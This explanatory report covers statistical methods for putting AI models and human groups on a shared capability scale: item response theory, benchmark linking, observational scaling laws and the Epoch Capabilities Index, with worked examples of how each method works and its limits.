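# Placing people and AI models on one capability scale

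## What would it take to put a person and an AI model on one scale?

Researchers measure what AI models can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark gives a percentage score, but scores on different benchmarks have no fixed relation to each other. Psychometricians, the statisticians of human testing, faced the same problem decades ago with school and admissions exams, and their methods for putting different exams on one scale carry over to AI with few changes. These methods give every model a position on the scale, even if no two models took the same set of tests. In principle, a group of people can get a position too. The scale could then help show what raw scores cannot, which is how far apart weak and strong human performers are compared with the progress of AI, and whether that distance differs between fields.

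### Gaps in the score table

Benchmarks quickly become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 text benchmarks with the statistical noise expected from a finite number of questions. On 29 benchmarks, the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors, well within the noise, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation. The paper allows for a lot of noise, treating a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, and a smaller allowance would reduce the number of benchmarks classed this way. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated changed little when the allowance varied.

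Old benchmarks are too easy to separate the newest models, and new ones are so hard that old models all score near zero. Evaluators therefore run different models on different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after excluding every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

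Most benchmarks come without a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference articles that introduced or substantially revised a language-model benchmark, and found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of them. Even when a baseline exists, it may rest on very few people. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, collected published baselines, including two for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. One is 40%, from a single computer science PhD student, and the other is 90%, from a single three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the Lab's human groups had only two to four scores each.

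### From a score to a capability

*AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a thermometer to distinguish scoring from measuring. The height of the mercury is a score. It measures temperature because physicists know how mercury expands with heat. Likewise, to measure an AI model or a group of people, an analyst needs a rule that connects the percentage score on a test to an underlying quantity, called the latent capability. The analyst can't observe this capability directly, so they infer it from test scores, assuming that it determines how well the model or group does.

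A widely used rule needs two facts about each item, where an item can be a single question or a whole benchmark. The difficulty of an item is the capability at which a test-taker can expect to score 50%. The slope is how sharply the expected score rises as capability passes that point. With C for capability, D for difficulty and a for slope, the rule is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

P is the chance of a right answer on a single question, or the expected score on a whole benchmark. With a slope of 1, a test-taker one unit below the difficulty should score 27%, one unit above 73%, two units above 88%, and three units above 95%. With a slope of 2, a test-taker only one unit above the difficulty should score 88%.

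This is the two-parameter logistic model, named for the two numbers that describe the item. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models and traces it to work by Frederic Lord in 1952 and Allan Birnbaum in 1968. The S-shaped curve, which statisticians call the link function, is an assumption. Ho and colleagues justify it by supposing that a score rises roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is much too hard or much too easy.

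Run backwards, the curve turns a score into a capability. The natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logit of a score p, and the model makes it equal to a(C − D). It follows that:

C = D + logit(p) / a

The logit stretches both ends of the percentage scale, so going from 95% to 98% is nearly as long a step as going from 50% to 73%.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction, because someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. The three-parameter version of the model starts the curve at this guessing floor, g, instead of at zero:

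P(correct) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A test-taker whose capability equals the difficulty now scores 62.5% on a four-option test. The backward calculation uses ln((p − g)/(1 − p)) instead of the logit.

The correction makes a considerable difference to the human range, which is the distance on a scale between a stated low group and a stated high group. On MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the benchmark's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The two groups are 2.8 logits apart without a floor and 3.8 apart with a floor of 25%, because 34.5% is a much weaker result when chance accounts for most of it.

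Some scores can't be converted into a position on the scale. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, reports that skilled non-experts scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number. Three volunteers answered everything correctly on VPCT, a visual puzzle benchmark, and a perfect score implies an infinite capability. Statisticians handle such scores by assuming how capabilities are distributed across the population. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, points out that the resulting estimates are too high for test-takers below the average and too low for those above it. A human range that spans the average will therefore tend to come out too short.

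### A worked example

This example uses two invented benchmarks, A and B. By convention, A has difficulty 0 and slope 1. For now, we assume that B also has slope 1 and that neither test rewards guessing. Three models and one group of graduate students have the following scores.

| Test-taker | Score on A | Score on B | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | none | 0 |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% | 2 |
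| Model Z | none | 50% | 3 |
| Graduate students | none | 73% | 4 |

Model X scored 50% on A, so its capability equals A's difficulty, which is 0. Model Y scored 88% on A, a logit of 2, so its capability is 2. Y also scored 27% on B, a logit of −1, so B's difficulty is one unit above Y's capability, at 3. Everyone else who took B can now be placed on the scale. Z scored 50%, so Z is at 3. The students scored 73%, a logit of 1, so they are at 3 + 1 = 4. That is four units above Model X, although the students and Model X took no test in common.

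Linking places different tests on one scale by using test-takers or items that the tests share. Here Model Y is the only link, which was enough only because the example assumed B's slope. To estimate the slope as well, an analyst needs a second test-taker with results on both benchmarks. Suppose evaluators now run Model Z on A, and Z scores 95%. Z then stands at 2.9, B's difficulty is also 2.9, B's slope is 1.04, and the students land at 3.9, almost where they were. If Z had scored 98% instead, it would stand at 3.9, B's slope would drop to 0.52, and the students would move up to 5.8. A difference of three percentage points in one model's score on a nearly saturated benchmark would move the students by almost two units, even though their own test results stayed the same.

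With a real table, an analyst estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. Chance distortions in the scores do less damage when more benchmarks link the people and models being compared. A human group with scores on only two or three benchmarks remains vulnerable to these distortions, however many models are in the table.

### Zero, unit and overlap

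The scores don't determine the scale's origin or unit, so placing benchmark A at zero was a convention. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and so every expected score, unchanged. Multiplying all capabilities and difficulties by ten and dividing all slopes by ten also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the origin and unit by giving the common-sense benchmark WinoGrande difficulty 0 and slope 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of their scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses more readable numbers.

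A test-taker at 4 is therefore not twice as capable as one at 2, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. But if one human range is twice as long as another, it stays twice as long whatever zero and unit are chosen. Fields can therefore be compared on this scale, because those comparisons are between distances.

The conventions cause problems when analysts fit two sets of data separately. *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) describes the usual practice of setting the test-takers' average capability to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. If an analyst does this separately for novices and experts, both groups average 0 and the gap between them disappears. The same items also get different values in the two fits. To put both fits on one scale, the analyst needs a conversion of the form C* = uC + v, and has to work out u and v from items or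 test-takers that appear in both sets.

Testing programmes for people often link two groups with an anchor test, a set of questions that both groups answer. With AI models, it is easier to have the same test-takers answer all the questions. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) had answers from more than 3,000 models to every question in each benchmark they studied, so they could divide the questions into sets of at least a hundred, fit each set separately and then align the results. People get tired and have to be paid by the hour, so no group of specialists is likely to sit 38 benchmarks.

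Without any overlap, the method fails. If Model Y had no score on B and Model Z had none on A, the example would split into two unconnected groups, with X and Y in one and Z and the students in the other. B's difficulty could then be 3 or 300, and every score would fit equally well. *Subset connectedness*, in the documentation for Winsteps' rating software, warns that any result across such groups is one of infinitely many equally likely solutions. The analyst can then connect the groups only by making an assumption. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* gives the example of examinees assigned to different judges at random, where it is reasonable to assume that each judge saw the same average ability. Human baselines allow no such assumption, because in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data, people without special skills mostly took tests that people find easy,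 and experts mostly took hard ones.

### What the scale is for, and what it assumes

The PhD student and the Olympiad medallist are 2.6 logits apart on MATH, while crowd workers and experts are 3.8 logits apart on MMLU. Even if the groups were comparable, these figures wouldn't show that the human range is wider on MMLU, because each is in its own benchmark's units. A gap in logits is the benchmark's slope times the distance in capability. If MATH had a slope of 1 on a common scale and MMLU a slope of 2, the distances would be 2.6 and 1.9, and the range would be wider on MATH. Estimating the slopes requires test-takers who link the two benchmarks, and in practice those are AI models.

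Once the human groups are on the models' scale, a human range can also be measured by how much more training compute, or how many years of progress, models need to cross it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Suppose, with invented figures again, that novices in some field stand at 1 and experts at 4, and that models trained with ten times more compute stand 1.5 units higher. The range from novice to expert then corresponds to two orders of magnitude, or a hundredfold increase in training compute. If the best models gain one unit a year, crossing it takes three years. In a field where the range was only half an order of magnitude, models would go from novice to expert level within a single generation, and anyone planning around them would have little warning.

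Putting a person and an AI model on one scale depends on three conditions: people and models share enough tests, the tests fall in the same order of difficulty for both, and distances on the scale mean something. So far, they share few tests. The Lab's 2026 table, which includes its human groups, is only 6% full, with about six scores for the average test-taker. Crowd workers and experts have seldom taken the same benchmark, so much of the measured distance between two groups of people is estimated indirectly, through the scores of AI models.

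That detour is safe only if what is hard for models is also hard for people. Suppose the graduate students in the worked example also took benchmark A and scored 40%. Benchmark A would put them at −0.4 and benchmark B at 4, and no single position could fit both results. The scale would then lack measurement invariance, which Takayama and Shimizu (2026) state as an assumption behind the shared difficulties and slopes in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They found that even among AI models, estimated abilities shifted systematically with how evaluators ran the test.

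A link function with a different shape might fit the same scores about as well but put different distances between the test-takers. Moses adds that equal intervals are harder to defend when items differ in slope.

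## How do observational scaling laws get a capability measure from benchmark scores?

An observational scaling law reduces a model's scores on several benchmarks to a few capability numbers and relates those numbers to training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method and showed how to express any model's capability as the compute that a chosen family of models would need to match it. Converting human test scores in the same way is one way to measure a human range in compute.

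### Putting capability between compute and scores

Ordinary scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers spend more compute on training. Developers train several models of different sizes with the same recipe and plot error against compute, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, which the developers extend to larger models. They estimate compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Benchmark scores can't pass 100%, so for them researchers replace the straight line with a logistic curve:

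logit(score) ≈ β × log(compute) + α

The values of β and α hold for one benchmark and one family, which is a set of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Families can score very differently with the same training compute. Phi-2 and Pythia-12B each took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, but Phi-2 scored 58% on MMLU and Pythia-12B scored 26%, barely above guessing. Most families contain only three to five models, too few to fit a reliable curve.

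To pool the families, Ruan and colleagues put capability between compute and scores. Their method has three equations:

score on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ · S

S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν

logit(score on a new task) ≈ β · S + α

S is a short list of capabilities, and the dot means that each capability is multiplied by a weight before they are all added up. Only the equation for compute depends on the family: θ is the rate at which a family turns compute into capability, and ν is its starting level. Two models with the same capabilities should therefore get the same scores, whoever trained them and at whatever cost. This lets an analyst fit one curve to models from every family, including models such as GPT-4 whose compute is secret. (The paper uses error rates where this version uses scores, which changes only signs and constants.)

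The benchmark equation is a straight line, whereas item response theory uses S-shaped curves, which stretch the two ends of the percentage scale. Strong test-takers are therefore closer together than they would be on an item response scale.

### Principal component analysis

Ruan and colleagues use principal component analysis to calculate the capabilities from the scores. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and each benchmark's average is subtracted from its column. The method then finds the weights, one per benchmark, that spread the models' weighted sums as widely as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always give a wider spread. With two benchmarks and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a model that is 10 points above average on the first and 20 points above on the second has a weighted sum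 of 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 22.

That weighted sum is the first principal component. Each later component is the weighted sum that spreads the models most widely while staying uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on all of them, the first component alone can reproduce most of the table. Statisticians measure how much it reproduces by the share of the total variance it explains.

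The table covered 77 base models from 21 families. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been further trained to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks tested general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, programming and languages other than English. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. The first is roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, the second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, had similar results, with three components explaining 98.6% of the variance.

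Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90% of the variation (R² > 0.9). This is limited evidence of a linear relationship, because many of the families have only three or four models, and a line usually fits so few rising points well. The second and third components were generally less closely related to compute. The first component separated models across about five orders of magnitude of compute, which no single benchmark did. Large models scored near the maximum on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and small models scored near chance on MMLU.

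### Did the predictions hold?

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and used them to predict the scores of the other 30. On several of the tasks, such as unscrambling words or subtracting three-digit numbers, other researchers had seen scores jump suddenly at a certain model size. With so many models on the plot, the jumps were steep but smooth S-curves. The three components predicted scores much more accurately than compute did. The method also predicted GPT-4's results from those of weaker models on two sets of agent tasks, which require many steps of action.

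In May 2024, the three researchers published their fitted formulas as predictions for future models. That September, they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which had far more training compute than any model used in the fit. The formulas predicted performance well on the tasks with apparent jumps. They were somewhat inaccurate for school mathematics problems that models answered without writing out their reasoning, but still more accurate than predictions based on compute.

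This check supports only part of the method. The formulas predict a new model's score on a task from that model's own benchmark scores, so success shows that capabilities predict performance on other tasks, but not that a given amount of compute still produces the same capability.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They fitted this curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The curves also held for most tasks when the researchers evaluated 2,400 further models, released up to March 2026.

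Mathematics was the main exception. On the hardest problems in MATH, the estimated top score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period studied. Some of that gain came from extra compute, since developers now train small models on much more text, but the top score at a fixed level of compute also rose. Zhang and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on their larger collection, and only the first component clearly rose with compute.

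### Turning a human score into compute

A capability number from principal component analysis has no natural unit. Ruan and colleagues therefore ask how much compute a reference family would have needed to reach the same capability, and they chose Llama-2 as the reference. For models in that family, the logit of the score on a task is w × log(compute) + b, and solving for compute gives:

log(equivalent compute) = (logit(score) − b) / w

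A model's logit is calculated from its capabilities, but the logit for a group of people can be calculated directly from the group's score on the task. One published formula, for models that write out their reasoning before answering GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has w = 2.04 and b = −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP and logarithms to base 10. Suppose one group of people scores 60% and another 90%. The logit of 60% is 0.41, so the weaker group's position is (0.41 + 5.53) / 2.04 = 2.91. That corresponds to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to what Meta used to train Llama-2-70B. The stronger group's position corresponds to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude higher.

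Ruan and colleagues fitted another curve for models that answered the same problems directly. In this fit, w is 1.09 and b is −4.77, and the range between the same two groups of people grows to 1.6 orders of magnitude of compute. A human range in compute is the distance in logits divided by w, so people look further apart when models improve more slowly with compute.

The choice of reference family matters just as much. MMLU has published human baselines of 34.5% for crowd workers and an estimated 89.8% for experts. The observational scaling laws paper lists MMLU scores and compute for its models, so we can roughly convert scores to compute by correcting for guessing and drawing a line through the smallest and largest models in a family. The table compares the results for Llama-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

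| Test | Reference curve | Lower group (FLOP) | Higher group (FLOP) | Human range (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, invented scores of 60% and 90% | Llama-2, with written reasoning | 8 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, same scores | Llama-2, answering directly | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 |
| MMLU, crowd workers and experts | Llama-2 | 2 × 10²² | 8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 |
| MMLU, same scores | Qwen1.5 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 |

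The training compute equivalent for experts is about 340 times that for crowd workers when Llama-2 is the reference, and nearly 6,000 times when Qwen1.5 is. Most of the higher positions are also extrapolations, because the largest Llama-2 model was trained with only 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Compute is a common unit for every field, so an analyst could use it to compare the human range in mathematics with the range in general knowledge without first building a shared capability scale. But the comparison would be fair only if the models used for both fields came from the same family and date and were prompted the same way. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the date matters most in mathematics, where the same human score would convert to much less compute with recent models than with those from 2024.

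The conversion also requires scores that keep rising with compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) examines 66 tasks and reports that scores on some of them level off or fall as models grow. If scores level off, a human score above the plateau matches no amount of compute. If they rise and then fall, one score can match two amounts of compute. Logistic scaling laws missed the models' accuracy by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a neural network that assumed no particular curve. An error of that size matters little near 50% but could move a human group's place on the scale a long way near 95%.

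### Where the method breaks down for people

A model's equivalent compute can be compared with its actual training compute, and the ratio shows how efficiently its developers trained it. The Phi models stood out for their efficiency by this measure, probably because Microsoft trained them on text that other models had generated, and the estimates leave out the compute used to generate it. People have no training compute, so this comparison can't be made for a group of people. The group's figure of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only the amount of compute at which Llama-2's curve reaches the group's score.

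The examples above also left out the capability measures, because each used a single test. Placing a group of people by its principal components would require its scores on all eight benchmarks, and no group has taken them all. Principal component analysis needs a nearly full table. The table of 77 models was missing less than 1% of its scores. Ruan and colleagues filled the gaps with each benchmark's average, ran the analysis, replaced the filled-in values with those the first component implied, and repeated the last two steps until the values settled.

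Applying this procedure to people would mean making up most of their scores. If crowd workers had only an MMLU score, their other seven scores would be filled in from the pattern among models. The original Llama-7B scored 36% on MMLU and 78% on HellaSwag, so crowd workers with a similar MMLU score would be assigned a similar HellaSwag score, however well people actually do on that test. The result would contain no information about people beyond their MMLU score. The larger tables that Ho and colleagues and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled are missing far too many scores for this approach.

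### Is the main component a capability or just model size?

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, questions what the first principal component measures. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The first component explained at least 73% of the variance. In a typical run, it tracked the number of parameters more closely than any other component did, with an R² of 0.53. Kearns concludes that it is largely a stand-in for model size.

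The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion. If larger models really are more capable, a good measure of capability has to rise with size, just as children's scores on a good reading test rise with age. The finding is more troubling for comparisons with people, who differ from one another for reasons such as schooling and practice. A component that captures what models gain from being larger may not capture the difference between a novice and an expert.

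Kearns also objects that principal component analysis treats all variation in the scores as capability, including quirks of a single benchmark such as confusing instructions. Latent factor models, which psychologists use for human tests, give each test its own error term, but they don't account for model size, which has no counterpart in human testing. Kearns therefore combines the two approaches in a model where size influences several capabilities, the capabilities determine the scores through a logistic curve, and each subtask has its own error term.

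An ordinary factor model with straight lines produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the combined model, which uses a logistic curve and includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the logistic curve but no size term gave almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. At least in these data, the straight-line assumption therefore seems to have created much of the first factor's dominance, although Kearns attributes the change to the inclusion of size. Ruan and colleagues also assume straight lines in their benchmark equation.

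Kearns then tested how well each method's capabilities carried over to a new subtask. Kearns estimated the capabilities from 18 subtasks, then used the weakest 80% of results on the remaining one to predict the strongest 20%. The combined model predicted better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 subtasks. Its average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for theirs, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask about sequences of events. Both methods predicted much better than size alone, whose error was 3.56.

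Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, are harsher about the 2024 method. They say it fits poorly and predicts weakly because it has too many separate coefficients. In their alternative, each family has its own starting level, but all families gain equally from extra parameters and data. They also use a logistic curve with a guessing floor for every benchmark. If they are right about the shared gains, families that grow in the same way should give similar human ranges, and the gap between Llama-2 and Qwen1.5 in the table above would need another explanation. Like Kearns's model, theirs includes a term for model size, which has no equivalent for a human group.

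### Estimating ability from individual questions

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by estimating ability separately from compute. It fits an item response model to individual questions, each with its own difficulty and slope, and then fits a straight line relating each model's ability to the logarithm of its compute. To predict a benchmark score at some level of compute, it reads the ability off the line and averages the chances of success at that ability over all the questions. The item response model doesn't use compute, so it can also estimate a person's ability.

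Their data came from 6,612 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models had between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, and their developers had trained them on 25 mixtures of text. All of them had answered the same 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks. The researchers used five of the mixtures to estimate the questions' difficulties and slopes. For models trained on the other 20, they used only 50 questions per benchmark, choosing each one to be as informative as possible given the answers so far. They tested whether curves fitted to small models could predict which of two mixtures would give the better model at 1 billion parameters.

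On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the new method matched the best conventional scaling law, which used every question. It did better on four others. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, where the questions are so alike in difficulty and slope that each answer provides little information about ability. Abilities estimated on an easy set of science questions also predicted how scores on a harder set would rise with compute.

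People could sit a fifty-question test, and they wouldn't need to take every benchmark. But the method is efficient partly because it uses data that a single person can't provide. Truong and colleagues record the probability that an AI model gives to the correct option, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In a simulation of the simplest statistical model, which has no slopes, this let them estimate the questions' difficulties accurately from two test-takers, compared with at least 64 for right-or-wrong answers. For a group of people, the share who answer a question correctly might serve the same purpose.

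The study's models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers warn that difficulties estimated under one test set-up may not carry over to another. They leave fitting abilities shared by all benchmarks to future work. A human group could be placed on such a scale only if someone had recorded its answers to each question, but the human baselines described so far are percentages for whole benchmarks.

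## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put many benchmarks on one axis?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as a single item with one difficulty and one slope, and estimates each model's capability from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on. The calculation needs only one percentage per benchmark, which is the form most human baselines take, so a group of people could be added as another row in the score table. However, that row would cover few benchmarks and often be full of scores near 100%, which the calculation handles least well.

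### Fitting the original scale

Ho and colleagues use the two-parameter logistic model, in which the expected score depends on the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty. Psychometricians usually fit it to right and wrong answers on individual questions. Ho and colleagues fit it to benchmark averages, because they wanted to cover a wide range of tasks and many benchmarks come without question-level results. Each model's answers to the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU are therefore reduced to one number.

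A benchmark's slope reflects how much its questions differ in difficulty. If all the questions were equally hard, a model slightly below that level would fail most of them and a model slightly above it would pass most, so the slope would be steep. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the average score rises gradually as models get stronger, so the slope is shallow.

The fit estimates 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes from a table of 1,324 scores, or about five scores per unknown. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A standard least-squares program calculates the expected score for each filled cell of the table, compares it with the actual score, and adjusts all the unknowns together until the sum of the squared differences stops falling. Ho and colleagues also add a small penalty on large values (regularization), because otherwise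 the estimated capability of a model with only perfect scores would grow without limit. The calculation takes a few seconds.

With WinoGrande as the fixed reference, the estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the rise in the best models' capability over time comes from their benchmark scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

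### Two benchmarks with the same difficulty

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08 per index point. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
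|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near a capability score of 145, ARC-AGI separates models better than WeirdML does, because a ten-point difference in capability changes the benchmark score by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and only 20 on WeirdML. At much higher capability scores, WeirdML separates models better. By the logistic formula, models at 170 and 175 should score 99.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, which is too close for any evaluator to tell apart, but 88% and 91% on WeirdML.

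Suppose a group of people scores 80%. On WeirdML, that score puts the group at 163, and on ARC-AGI, at 152. If the true figure were 85%, the group would move up by more than four points on WeirdML and less than two on ARC-AGI. The error from a small human sample is therefore larger on a shallow benchmark.

Any benchmark measures a model's capability less precisely when the model scores near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates this loss of precision using a simplified version of the index. A score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4.

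### From Rosetta units to index points

Few readers have any feel for the gap between 1.81 and 2.65, so the ECI stretches and shifts the scale until Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. With C for capability in Rosetta units, the units of the original scale:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

In the original paper, the two models are 0.84 units apart, so one Rosetta unit equals about 24 index points. This conversion gives GPT-4 a score of 125, close to the 126 in Epoch's index table from summer 2026. The conversion is approximate because Epoch has since added models and benchmarks and refitted the index.

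The index fixes the scores of its two anchor models, so those scores have no uncertainty. Any error in the measured gap between them changes the size of the index's unit instead. If the fit makes that gap 10% too short, every other distance on the index will be about 11% too long. Comparisons between human ranges would still hold, because all the ranges would be stretched by the same proportion.

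According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the original paper and two DeepMind researchers co-wrote it, but Epoch has full rights over the index.

### The Bayesian version

In 2026, Epoch replaced its fitting method with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method keeps the same logistic curve, but it treats noise differently and gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

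A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing any data. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty treat every value from −50 to 50 on an internal scale as equally likely. Its prior for slopes is centered around 1, with a spread estimated from the data. Epoch sets the internal scale's origin by requiring the difficulties to add up to zero, and its unit by requiring the slopes to have a geometric mean of 1. These constraints replace the special role that WinoGrande had. Epoch then converts the results to index points.

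The new noise model is the larger change. Least squares counts a miss of three percentage points the same at 50% as at 97%, although near the top three points can correspond to a large difference in capability. Epoch now assumes that scores scatter around the expected score μ in a beta distribution, a family of curves that lives strictly between 0 and 1. Its standard deviation is:

standard deviation = 2σ_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

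Here σ_b is the noise of benchmark b at an expected score of 50%, and each benchmark has its own value. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls from 10 points at an expected score of 50% to 3.4 points at 97% and 2 points at 99%. A three-point miss is therefore trivial when the expected score is near 50% but substantial when it is near 100%.

The software then draws at least 4,000 complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each plausible given the scores. A model's published ECI is its average over the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which its capability is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more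 capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The same method would work for comparing two groups of people, or a group and a model.

Scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, which is reassuring for the upper part of the scale. This average excludes weaker models, and unskilled people might score in their range.

A model now needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, after normalization, to be included in the index. Once it qualifies, its scores outside that range count too. Many of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's human groups, with only two to four scores each, would not qualify.

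### Current scores and their uncertainty

Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on its release in November 2026. It and GPT-6.2 Astra hold the top two places, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) had listed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 169, GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166.

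How precise are such figures? Epoch AI published 90% intervals for models released up to the summer of 2026, using the method that came before the Bayesian one:

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 159 to 166 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159 to 165 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150 | 149 to 151 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | anchor |
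| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | anchor |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121 to 130 |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 114 | 106 to 118 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96 | 86 to 103 |

The intervals are narrow near GPT-5 and wider further away, partly because each one describes a position relative to the anchors. They are widest for the old, weak models. According to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch concentrates its testing on the strongest models, so coverage of smaller ones is patchier. If a group of people performed about as well as LLaMA-7B, they would be in a part of the scale where even the models' positions are uncertain by almost ten points either way.

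A model's score can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The October figures were 169 and 166, so the gap grew by only one point. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that every refit uses all the data together, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Comparisons between a human group and a model should therefore use scores from the same fit.

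A high position on the index does not mean a model can do a given job. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

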